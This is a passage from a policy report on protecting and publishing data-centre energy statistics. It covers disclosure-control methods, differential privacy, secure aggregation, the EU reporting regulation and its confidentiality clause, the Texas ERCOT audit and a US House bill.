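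A delay makes the figures less useful to rivals without making the estimates less accurate. If a firm's capacity doubles every year, its figure from two years ago is only a quarter of its current capacity. But EIA cannot rely mainly on delay because, as Kinyon points out, CIPSEA sets no end date for protection. EIA can set a time limit on protection for data it bases instead on an exemption to the Freedom of Information Act. EIA's *Policy for Statistical Tables Based on Historical Electric Power Survey Information* (2003) covers disclosure control for tables made from old electricity surveys that respondents answered under a pledge of confidentiality.

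An index number shows growth without showing size. EIA could set South's capacity in 2026 at 100 and publish 130 for the next year. Rivals would learn that the region's capacity had grown by 30%, which is close to A's own growth if A owns nearly all of it. If anyone later learned the 2026 total, they could convert the whole series into megawatts. sdcTools advises that ratios and indexes usually need no protection unless outsiders can estimate the underlying quantity. Utilisation rates may well be an exception, because outsiders can estimate capacity.

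Some firms may agree to publication, which the CIPSEA pledge allows, according to EIA's *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017). The office would need B's consent as well as A's to publish South's total, because the total would let A estimate B's capacity to within 14%. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* reports that the US agricultural statistics service required consent from every firm at risk in its crop and livestock estimates. Firms could withdraw their consent at any time and had to renew it every five years. A series that depends on two firms' consent could therefore end just when the figures became embarrassing to one of them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which surveys international investment, used such waivers only "on very rare occasions".

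Finally, the office can distort the data slightly before adding them up. With multiplicative noise, it multiplies each firm's figure by a random factor, for example one near 0.9 or 1.1. In a region with many small firms the errors mostly cancel, while in a region with one giant they remain. Suppose A and C in South draw 1.1, while B and D draw 0.9. The published total is

60 × 1.1 + 35 × 0.9 + 3 × 1.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 102.6 MW.

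B knows only that the true total lies between 93 and 114 MW, so A could have up to 79 MW. Had A drawn 0.9 and B 1.1, the published total would be 97.6 MW. B could subtract its own figure and estimate A at 62.6 MW. That is closer to the truth than the 65 MW B would get from the exact total, although B could not know it was closer.

The Census Bureau decided to use this kind of noise for the 2026 survey of manufacturers' energy use, which it runs for EIA. Kinyon was concerned that users want real data and that it is unclear how much distortion they will accept or how an agency should describe it. Another concern was that noise can hide real changes between years, so an agency usually has to distort a large firm's figures in the same direction every time. But if A's factor stays at 1.1, the published growth rate of a region that A dominates will be close to A's real growth rate.

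The options can be compared by how much capacity B could think A has in South, where A really has 60 MW.

| What the office publishes | B's upper limit for A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total, with consent | 65 MW | Depends on A and B continuing to agree |
| Exact total, two years late | 65 MW | Out of date, and not allowed under CIPSEA without consent |
| Total with noise, 102.6 MW | 79 MW | Less reliable totals and changes |
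| Range, 75 to 150 MW | 115 MW | Hides moderate growth |
| Total merged with F's and G's region | 125 MW | No figure for South alone |
| Index only | None, unless B learns the base | No figure for size |

Planners would probably find an exact national total most useful when combined with regional capacity in wide bands. An office would still need to check that readers could not use the national total and the lower and upper ends of the bands to work out a region's capacity too precisely.

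### Why differential privacy costs so much here

Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used for population counts from the 2020 census, is a stricter way to set the amount of noise. It limits how much a published result can depend on any one respondent. If the office ran its calculation with and without A's data, the probability of any given result could differ by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the office chooses. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more protection and requires more noise.

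For a total, the office can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If Δ is the most that one respondent could add to the total, the noise has

standard deviation = √2 × Δ ÷ ε.

In North the largest contribution is 45 MW, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation is 1.41 × 45, or about 64 MW, while the true total is 100 MW. About one time in nine the error would be larger than the total, and half of those errors would make the published capacity negative. If 100 firms had 1 MW each, the standard deviation would be 1.4 MW, which almost all users could accept. The method distorts population counts little because one person adds only 1 to a large total.

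The office could cut the standard deviation to 5 MW by raising ε to 12.7, but the two probabilities could then differ by a factor of more than 300,000, so the guarantee would give firms very little protection. It could instead promise only to hide differences of up to 15% in a firm's figure. Then Δ would be 6.75 MW and the standard deviation about 9.5 MW at ε = 1. That loss of accuracy is more reasonable, although the noise would still obscure most quarterly growth. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee, since four quarterly totals at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 4.

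### Adding up figures that nobody sees

All these methods assume that firms will give the office their true figures. Firms that won't can use secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a total together without showing their figures to each other or to any official.

Suppose three firms have 45, 35 and 20 MW of capacity. Each firm picks two random numbers, then chooses a third so that all three add up to its capacity. Sums wrap around to zero at 1,000, so 1,045 counts as 45. Each firm then sends one number to each of three separate computers.

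| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum, after removing thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with 45 MW | 312 | 508 | 225 | 45 |
| Firm with 35 MW | 641 | 77 | 317 | 35 |
| Firm with 20 MW | 90 | 856 | 74 | 20 |
| Sum, after removing thousands | 43 | 441 | 616 | 100 |

Each computer adds up its column and publishes the result. The three results add up to 1,100, which counts as 100 MW. A single column reveals nothing about any firm's capacity, because its numbers look random. But if all three operators combined their columns, they could recover every figure, so the firms need to trust at least one of them.

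Employers in Greater Boston used a system of this kind in 2016 for a study of the pay gap between men and women. Researchers at Boston University built it for the Boston Women's Workforce Council, and 69 employers contributed pay data on about 112,600 employees. Each employer's web browser disguised its figures by adding random numbers to them. The university held the disguised figures and only the council could decrypt the random numbers, so neither could read an employer's pay data without the other's help.

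The method hides each firm's input, but firms can still use the total to make inferences about each other. The firm with 35 MW can subtract its own capacity from the 100 MW total and conclude that the largest firm has at most 65 MW. If there were only two firms, each could work out the other's figure exactly. The participants therefore still need a disclosure rule. They could build the p-percent test into the calculation, so that the computers release a total only if it passes.

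The method also does not show whether a firm has entered a true figure. EIA can compare an operator's answer with utility data, but a figure the firm never reveals is hard to check. Since EIA already has the legal power to collect answers and protect them, the method would add little to a domestic survey. It seems more promising for an international total, because American and Chinese firms would be unlikely to send their figures to each other's governments.

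### Letting researchers see the records

Researchers who need more detail than an office can publish may be able to work with the confidential records under supervision. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2025) describes how this would work at its headquarters in Washington. The researcher's employer signs an agreement with EIA, and each member of the team takes training, signs a non-disclosure agreement and affirms that they are a US citizen. EIA expected about 20 applicants a year. PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Input on Securing Sensitive Energy Data* (2026) reports that a second notice, open for comment until the end of March 2026, kept that estimate.

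Researchers in the federal government's shared research centres swear an oath, and everything they produce stays confidential until officials have reviewed it, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Methods Handbook*. EIA would also have to compare each new table with those it had already published. If one researcher published a total for all data centres in a state and another published the total for all except the largest, a reader could subtract one from the other to get the largest data centre's figure.

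This kind of access is little help to a planner who wants to know South's capacity, because the researcher may know the figure but cannot publish it. The citizenship condition also excludes most foreign researchers, including those who might want to compare American data with their own country's.

### When rivals share recent data

An industry association could collect the figures instead of a government, but it would have to consider competition law. Companies that know each other's recent prices or spare capacity can keep prices high without making an explicit agreement. For example, a cloud company that learns its rivals' accelerators are nearly all rented out can raise its prices with little fear of losing customers, because its rivals have little room for them.

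In 1992 the European Commission banned an exchange that let tractor makers in the United Kingdom see each other's sales, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 1998. Under US guidance for health care, which other industries also followed, the antitrust authorities would normally not challenge an exchange if an outside party collected the data, the figures were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each statistic, and no firm made up more than 25% of it. North passes the p-percent rule but would fail this test because A has 45% of the region's capacity. The authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023, and the Justice Department called it too permissive about sharing information, so meeting its conditions now gives a company less assurance than it used to.

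Firms that answer a compulsory government survey are obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other, so they face much less risk under competition law. But government publication can still raise prices. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, probably because the firms could now see what their rivals were charging. A statistical office should therefore be more careful about publishing recent rental prices and utilisation rates than annual electricity use.

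### How much is already public?

Outsiders can already find out so much about data centres that it is fair to ask whether this protection is worthwhile. Companies announce large sites to investors, planning files describe buildings and generators, and satellite images show construction and cooling equipment. *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, an article by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, puts the power demand of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1.2 GW and reports that Meta has arranged for 813 generators at its data centre in El Paso. National totals can also be estimated without firms' answers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses equipment shipments and models to project that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030.

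This is a good argument against treating a site's existence, owner or approximate size as secret. It is much weaker for electricity use, because a photograph of the roof does not show a site's average load. Outside estimates of capacity can also be far off. Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was about 1.8 times too high, although it drew partly on satellite images. Rivals would learn something new from an official total that exposed the true figure.

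Public information also makes an official total more dangerous. The p-percent rule assumes that B knows little about the smaller operators. Suppose B can use planning files to estimate the combined capacity of C, D and E in North to within 20%, or between 16 and 24 MW. B can then subtract that as well as its own 35 MW:

100 − 35 − 24 = 41 MW and 100 − 35 − 16 = 49 MW.

B now knows A's 45 MW to within 9%, so North should fail at *p* = 15. The pq rule, an extension of the p-percent rule, makes this adjustment. Its second number, *q*, is the percentage within which rivals can already estimate the other contributions, and a cell is unsafe if

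*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/*q*) × *x*₁.

For North, the left side is 20 MW and the right side is (15/20) × 45, or about 34 MW. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices* records that the pq rule was EIA's main rule in 2004. The pq rule would suit data centres well, and EIA would have to lower *q* as outside estimates improved.

On one of its coal survey forms, EIA sensibly treats each company's name and address and the type and location of its mine as public, but protects the company's revenue. A government could similarly publish a list of data centres with their owners and locations, and keep each site's electricity use and utilisation secret. It could compile the list from planning records, so that it did not have to rely on confidential survey answers, and leave out sites with a real security risk.

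## How the European Union and Texas publish data centre figures

The European Union and Texas both limit what the public can learn about individual data centres. Since 2024 the EU has required a yearly report from each large site, but it publishes only totals and averages. In autumn 2026 the company that runs the main Texas power grid surveyed more than 400 projects whose developers want a connection. It will publish an individual project's answers only if the developer agrees.

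### What operators in Europe report

Article 12 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires member states to make data centres publish information about their energy performance, except for trade secrets. It also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to build a database that is open to the public "on an aggregated level". Data centres that serve only defence and civil protection are exempt.

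The European Commission used its powers under the directive to set the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024). The regulation covers data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power. Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, although the first deadline, for 2023 data, was 15 September 2024. They file a separate report for each data centre on a campus. The proposed US Form EIA-872 would treat a campus with shared power and cooling as one facility, so the two systems' site counts would not be comparable.

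| What operators report | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The site and how it runs | 7 | Owner, municipality, type of data centre, backup for power and cooling |
| Energy and sustainability | 18 | Installed IT power, total energy, energy used by IT equipment, water, reused heat |
| IT capacity | 2 | Server performance score, storage |
| Data traffic | 4 | Data flowing in and out |

The database calculates PUE and three other ratios from these items. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the cubic metres of water a site takes in divided by the megawatt-hours its IT equipment uses. The other two are the share of energy that the site passes on as useful heat and the share that comes from renewable sources.

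The 31 items do not include a count of accelerators. The server score comes from a standard efficiency test, and operators may look it up by the model of a server's CPU, so it is probably a poor measure of the computing power of a hall full of GPUs. Operators also need only include servers installed since the regulation took effect in June 2024.

Colocation operators have a further difficulty because their tenants own the servers. The European Data Centre Association's *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024) notes that operators may set up an anonymous system for collecting tenants' figures, but that tenants need not use it. Uptime Intelligence, a data centre research group, proposed that whoever runs the IT equipment should report its capacity directly to the database under an anonymous identifier, so that tenants would not have to tell operators how much computing they own.

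Installed IT power is normally the combined power rating of the equipment in the building, but an operator that cannot work this out may instead report the largest IT load the building could support. A site with 8 MW of equipment and room for 20 MW could therefore report either number. Operators have to state which measure they used, but the published total adds the two kinds of figure together.

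### What the public can see

The Commission publishes nine figures for each member state and for the EU as a whole, on a dashboard linked from its website. They are the number of sites that reported, the number in each size band, their total installed IT power, total energy use and total water use, and the average of each of the four ratios. The top size band starts at 10 MW, so an 11 MW site falls in the same band as a 500 MW site.

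The averages need careful reading, because the regulation weights each site's PUE by its total energy use. Suppose two sites each use 100 GWh for computing, one with a PUE of 1.2 and the other with 1.8. Their total energy use is 120 + 180 = 300 GWh, so their combined PUE is 300/200 = 1.5. The regulation's method gives

(120 × 1.2 + 180 × 1.8) ÷ 300 = 1.56.

Dividing a country's total data centre energy use by its published PUE therefore underestimates the energy used for computing somewhat. Weighting each data centre's PUE by its IT energy use when calculating the national average would remove the error.

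The regulation's protection against accidental disclosure is also weak. It allows an average for a type or size of data centre only if the category contains at least three sites. The rule counts sites rather than companies, so three sites with one owner would pass. The regulation sets no minimum for national totals. If only one data centre in a small country reported, publishing that country's energy total would reveal the site's consumption, which another article of the regulation requires the Commission to keep secret.

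### What 770 reports can show

About 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an April article for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe. They had a combined 6.4 GW of installed IT power and an average PUE of 1.36. These results probably describe the first round, covering 2023, which the Commission analysed in a July 2025 report. The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If that means 80% of the reporting sites, it had good data for about 29% of eligible sites.

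The 6.4 GW covers only the sites that reported, so it is not the EU's total capacity. Dividing it by 0.36, the share of sites that reported, does not give a reliable total. The result is 17.8 GW, but the Greek technology site InfoCom reported an estimate of only 12 GW for the EU in 2025. The sites that reported averaged 8.3 MW. If the other 1,370 or so made up the whole difference between 6.4 and 12 GW, they would average 4.1 MW. Their true average is probably lower, because the 12 GW also includes growth since 2023 and may include sites too small to have to report. Large operators therefore seem to have reported more often than small ones, and the database may cover more than half of the EU's capacity with about a third of its sites.

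Missing reports distort national totals more, because one missing hyperscale site can lower the total by more than fifty missing server rooms would. They distort changes between years even more. If a country has 100 eligible sites of 8 MW each, and 36 report in one year and 60 in the next, its published total rises by 67%, from 288 to 480 MW, even if no new capacity was built. The Commission could address this by also publishing growth for the sites that reported in both years.

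Low response can also distort the average PUE. If the missing sites used 40% of the electricity for computing and had a PUE of 1.7, the true figure for all sites would be about 1.50 instead of 1.36. The first round's energy total has another gap because operators that were technically unable to measure their energy use could leave it out and explain why.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the poor response. The duty to report applies directly throughout the EU, but each member state sets its own penalties. EUDCA pointed out in June 2024 that a country that had not yet written the directive into national law would very likely have no penalty for failing to report.

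### The dispute over Article 5(5)

Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all data about individual data centres confidential. It also classifies the data as commercially sensitive under EU laws on access to official documents and environmental information, which gives officials grounds for refusing requests for it.

The draft that the European Commission (2023) circulated in December 2023 did not contain that article and said only that the data would be published in aggregated form. In January 2024 DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked for stronger protection of business information. Schmidt and Joyner found that DIGITALEUROPE and Microsoft, in separate submissions, had proposed an identical new article, and that the Commission had added it to the final text almost word for word. AlgorithmWatch's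 *Copy, paste, govern*, based on research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, sets the passages side by side and quotes DIGITALEUROPE's concern about "access requests from competitors and NGOs".

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the clause's blanket protection and argued that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

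Irion's argument seems the strongest. EU law on environmental information allows officials to protect commercial secrets, but they have to weigh the public interest in each case, and Article 5(5) appears to settle every case in advance. The law also gives the public a stronger right to information about emissions. That helps people who want to know about a data centre's backup generators, but a court might not treat electricity use as an emission, because the pollution comes from a power station elsewhere.

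The clause also seems to conflict with the directive it is supposed to implement. An annex to the directive lists information that each site should make public, including its energy use. EUDCA, which represents the companies that benefit from the secrecy, told its members that the two approaches were "hard to reconcile" and that each member state would have to choose between them. The regulation justifies the clause by citing the directive's protection of trade secrets and its provision for opening the database only in aggregate. Neither provision requires every figure for every site to be secret. Operators can publish their own figures elsewhere even if the public database shows only totals.

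The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official speaking anonymously said the Commission had, as usual, adopted a text that reflected the feedback. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency while protecting confidential business information, and DIGITALEUROPE did not respond. Early in 2025, a senior Commission official had emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep site data confidential.

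On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to delete the clause, which they called "Microsoft's amendment", before the Commission finished revising the regulation (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

### A label for each site

The Commission kept the clause but made an exception for a new public label. The exception was already in the draft of March 2026, according to the law firm Philip Lee (2026). In the same draft, the European Commission (2026) restated that member states must require sites to publish the information listed in the directive. A revised draft followed on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation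 establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), followed on 21 September. Mondaq reports that the main change from the draft was the addition of nuclear energy.

From 15 August 2027, the database will produce a label each year for every site that has reported. The label will grade PUE from A (1.15 or less) to G (more than 1.9) and WUE from A (0.1 or less) to G (more than 1.0). According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), it will also show where the site's renewable and nuclear energy comes from and whether the site offers services to the grid. The label will not show total electricity use.

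Some outsiders may be able to calculate total electricity use anyway. If a label gives a WUE of 0.5 and a PUE of 1.3, and the local water company's records show that the site took 50,000 cubic metres in the same year, then its computers used 50,000 ÷ 0.5 = 100,000 MWh and the whole site used 130,000 MWh. This works only if the label gives the values as well as the grades and the site has no other source of water. The Commission therefore needs to judge each published ratio together with what a water company or a planning office may release.

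The label also gives inefficient operators a reason not to report. A site that is not reported gets no grade, and an operator expecting a G may prefer that where there is no penalty for not reporting. If many operators do this, the average PUE in the database will improve without any site becoming more efficient.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object to the regulation but could not amend it. Counted from 21 September, that period ended around 21 November. In November, Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026) still described the scheme as proposed. The regulation takes effect 20 days after it is published in the EU's Official Journal, which does not appear to have happened by early December.

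If Parliament had rejected the regulation, the public would have lost the labels, and the original Article 5(5) would have stayed in force with no exception. To remove the clause, its opponents need either a new regulation from the Commission or a court ruling.

### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, according to *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026). He assigned it to the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid, and paused approvals for new large projects until they finished. The pause did not apply to projects already approved and under construction, or to those that would generate their own power and not connect to the grid, according to *ERCOT says it plans to complete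 governor's data center audit by December* (KERA News, 2026).

ERCOT had good reason to check developers' claims, because by late July large users had requested 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of that. The audit verifies the information from the first batch of large projects that ERCOT is studying for connection. It also includes a "community impact survey" of 247 projects requesting at least 75 MW and 214 requesting between 25 and 75 MW.

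The survey has more than 250 questions in nine sections, on topics including energy, water, cooling, public subsidies, ownership and effects on the community, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, predicted that developers would find the questions about finances and ownership "very, very intrusive". Developers had until 12 October to reply and had to attest that their answers were accurate. ERCOT said it would report non-respondents to the regulator and the governor.

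By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered, even though the questionnaire was long and data centre developers in Texas had failed to answer the state's earlier surveys about water. The pause on approvals probably helped a lot, since no large project could move forward until the audit was complete.

ERCOT had told developers that it might publish aggregate results but would keep individual answers confidential. It later asked for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Only six of the 461 projects (about 1.3%) had agreed by 3 December. According to KEDT, ERCOT's Chad Seely thought concern about exact locations might partly explain this, so ERCOT will now ask developers to disclose only the county.

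Naming a project's county may reveal more about its location than developers hope. If a rural county has only one large project, the county's name identifies the site almost as well as coordinates would. But residents of a county with a dozen projects may not be able to tell which one will draw on their water supply unless ERCOT also publishes the project's name.

Seely refused to let developers choose which items to release, which he called an "à la carte menu". This keeps the published records comparable and stops a developer from advertising low water use while hiding high electricity use. But a company that objects only to publishing its electricity use will also withhold its water and noise figures, which its neighbours might want most. ERCOT could have put water and noise in one package and electricity in another, and let developers accept either.

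ERCOT plans to release the answers of consenting projects in January 2027, but regulators will not list the projects that refused. Readers could learn little about the other 455 projects from the six that had agreed, because developers with low water use or friendly neighbours have more reason to consent. At the time of that count, neither the aggregate report nor any findings were public. ERCOT was due to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the regulator on 17 December.

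### Two very different response rates

| | EU database | Texas survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Operators of sites with 500 kW or more of IT power | Developers of projects requesting 25 MW or more |
| What it covers | The past calendar year | Mostly projects waiting for a connection |
| Frequency | Every year | Once, so far |
| Response | 36% of eligible sites | 95% of projects |
| Public totals | Nine figures for each country and for the EU | An aggregate report, due in December 2026 |
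| Public figures for one site | Those on the label, from August 2027 | Only with the developer's consent |

The Texas total will not be comparable with the EU's, because European operators report what their equipment used last year, while many answers in Texas must be forecasts for buildings that do not exist yet. The Texas total would therefore have the same weaknesses as a connection queue, such as counting projects that are never built.

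People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that operators might stop reporting if each site's data were published, which is one of the Commission's arguments for secrecy. But nearly two-thirds of eligible sites had failed to report even with a promise of confidentiality. Texas got a far higher response rate by making permission to connect depend on the audit. This suggests that the EU's response rate depends more on the consequences for operators that don't report than on confidentiality.

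ERCOT promised developers confidentiality before they replied, so the Texas case does not prove that they would answer as readily if they expected publication. Very few consented to publication, which shows that most were unwilling to publish voluntarily. The European label will be a better test. If reporting falls in 2027 in countries with real penalties, the Commission's fear will look more reasonable.

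### A bill that makes publication the default

Article 5(5) of the EU rules keeps a site's data confidential unless the rules list it for publication. A bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9183, would instead make a site's report public except for confidential commercial information.

Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, on 8 June 2026, with Nanette Barragán as co-sponsor. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year. The 50 MW threshold applies to the combined total for a connected group of sites, so a company could not avoid reporting by dividing a campus into 40 MW buildings. The threshold is still 100 times the EU's and would leave out most data centres. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill grew out of a 2024 Senate proposal that would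 have made reports voluntary and set no threshold or penalties.

The effect of H.R. 9183 would depend on what counts as confidential. In 2019 the US Supreme Court, interpreting similar words in the Freedom of Information Act, held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. If the EPA took a similar view, operators could try to withhold their electricity figures by arguing that they had always kept them secret. Congress could prevent this by listing items that can never be confidential, such as annual electricity and water use.

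The bill also sets no amount for the penalty and gives the EPA no extra money to check reports. The bill and Ed Markey's Senate version will both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Barragán sits on one of the committees that would consider a new version, but it would still need to pass the Senate.

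### Who would use a single site's figures

Residents have the most to gain from publishing figures for each site. AlgorithmWatch reports that data centres use about half of the electricity in the Dublin area, but a household cannot tell from Ireland's national total how much a nearby data centre uses. The new label will help only a little, because it measures efficiency rather than total electricity use. A site with 200 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.12 would get an A while drawing 224 MW. A site with 5 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.5 would get a worse grade, even though it draws 7.5 MW, about a thirtieth as much.

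DIGITALEUROPE (2025) used the same fact to argue against putting total energy use on the label. It said the figure mainly reflects a site's size, so publishing it would make large, efficient sites look bad and might encourage operators to build several smaller ones. This is a fair objection to grading sites by their total consumption, but a weak reason to withhold the figure, because residents want to know how big a site is, and an operator that split up an efficient site would pay more for electricity every year.

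Grid planners need site-level figures too, but these do not have to be public. A grid company already meters the sites it serves. Under the EU regulation, each member state has access to all the reports from its own territory, and the data is meant to support planning. This makes it more useful to a government for planning than answers collected under the CIPSEA pledge in the United States, which officials may use only for statistics. Publication would mainly help outsiders, such as researchers who want to test an official forecast. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, wanted the EU to release detailed environmental data so that civil society could study it, and AlgorithmWatch reports that dozens of investors have called for site-level figures.

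DIGITALEUROPE argues that publishing a site's total energy use would let competitors work out its computing capacity and customer base. This risk is real but varies a great deal between sites. For a colocation site with 80 tenants, an annual total reveals almost nothing about any one of them. If a single AI developer uses the whole site, rivals could use the total to make a useful estimate of the developer's scale, and a sudden rise would show them that it was expanding. The estimate would still be out of date, because European operators do not report on 2026 until May 2027, and imprecise, because the same amount of electricity can represent very different amounts of computing, depending on the chips. For single-user sites, a government could publish consumption in wide bands or wait another year before publishing it.

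Hiding a large site's location does little for security, because planning files usually show it. But the European reports also describe how much backup power and cooling a site has, which could help a saboteur choose a target. Residents and investors don't need that information to judge a site's effect on the local grid or water supply. The Commission could therefore publish each site's annual electricity and water use while keeping its backup systems, server capacity and data traffic confidential.
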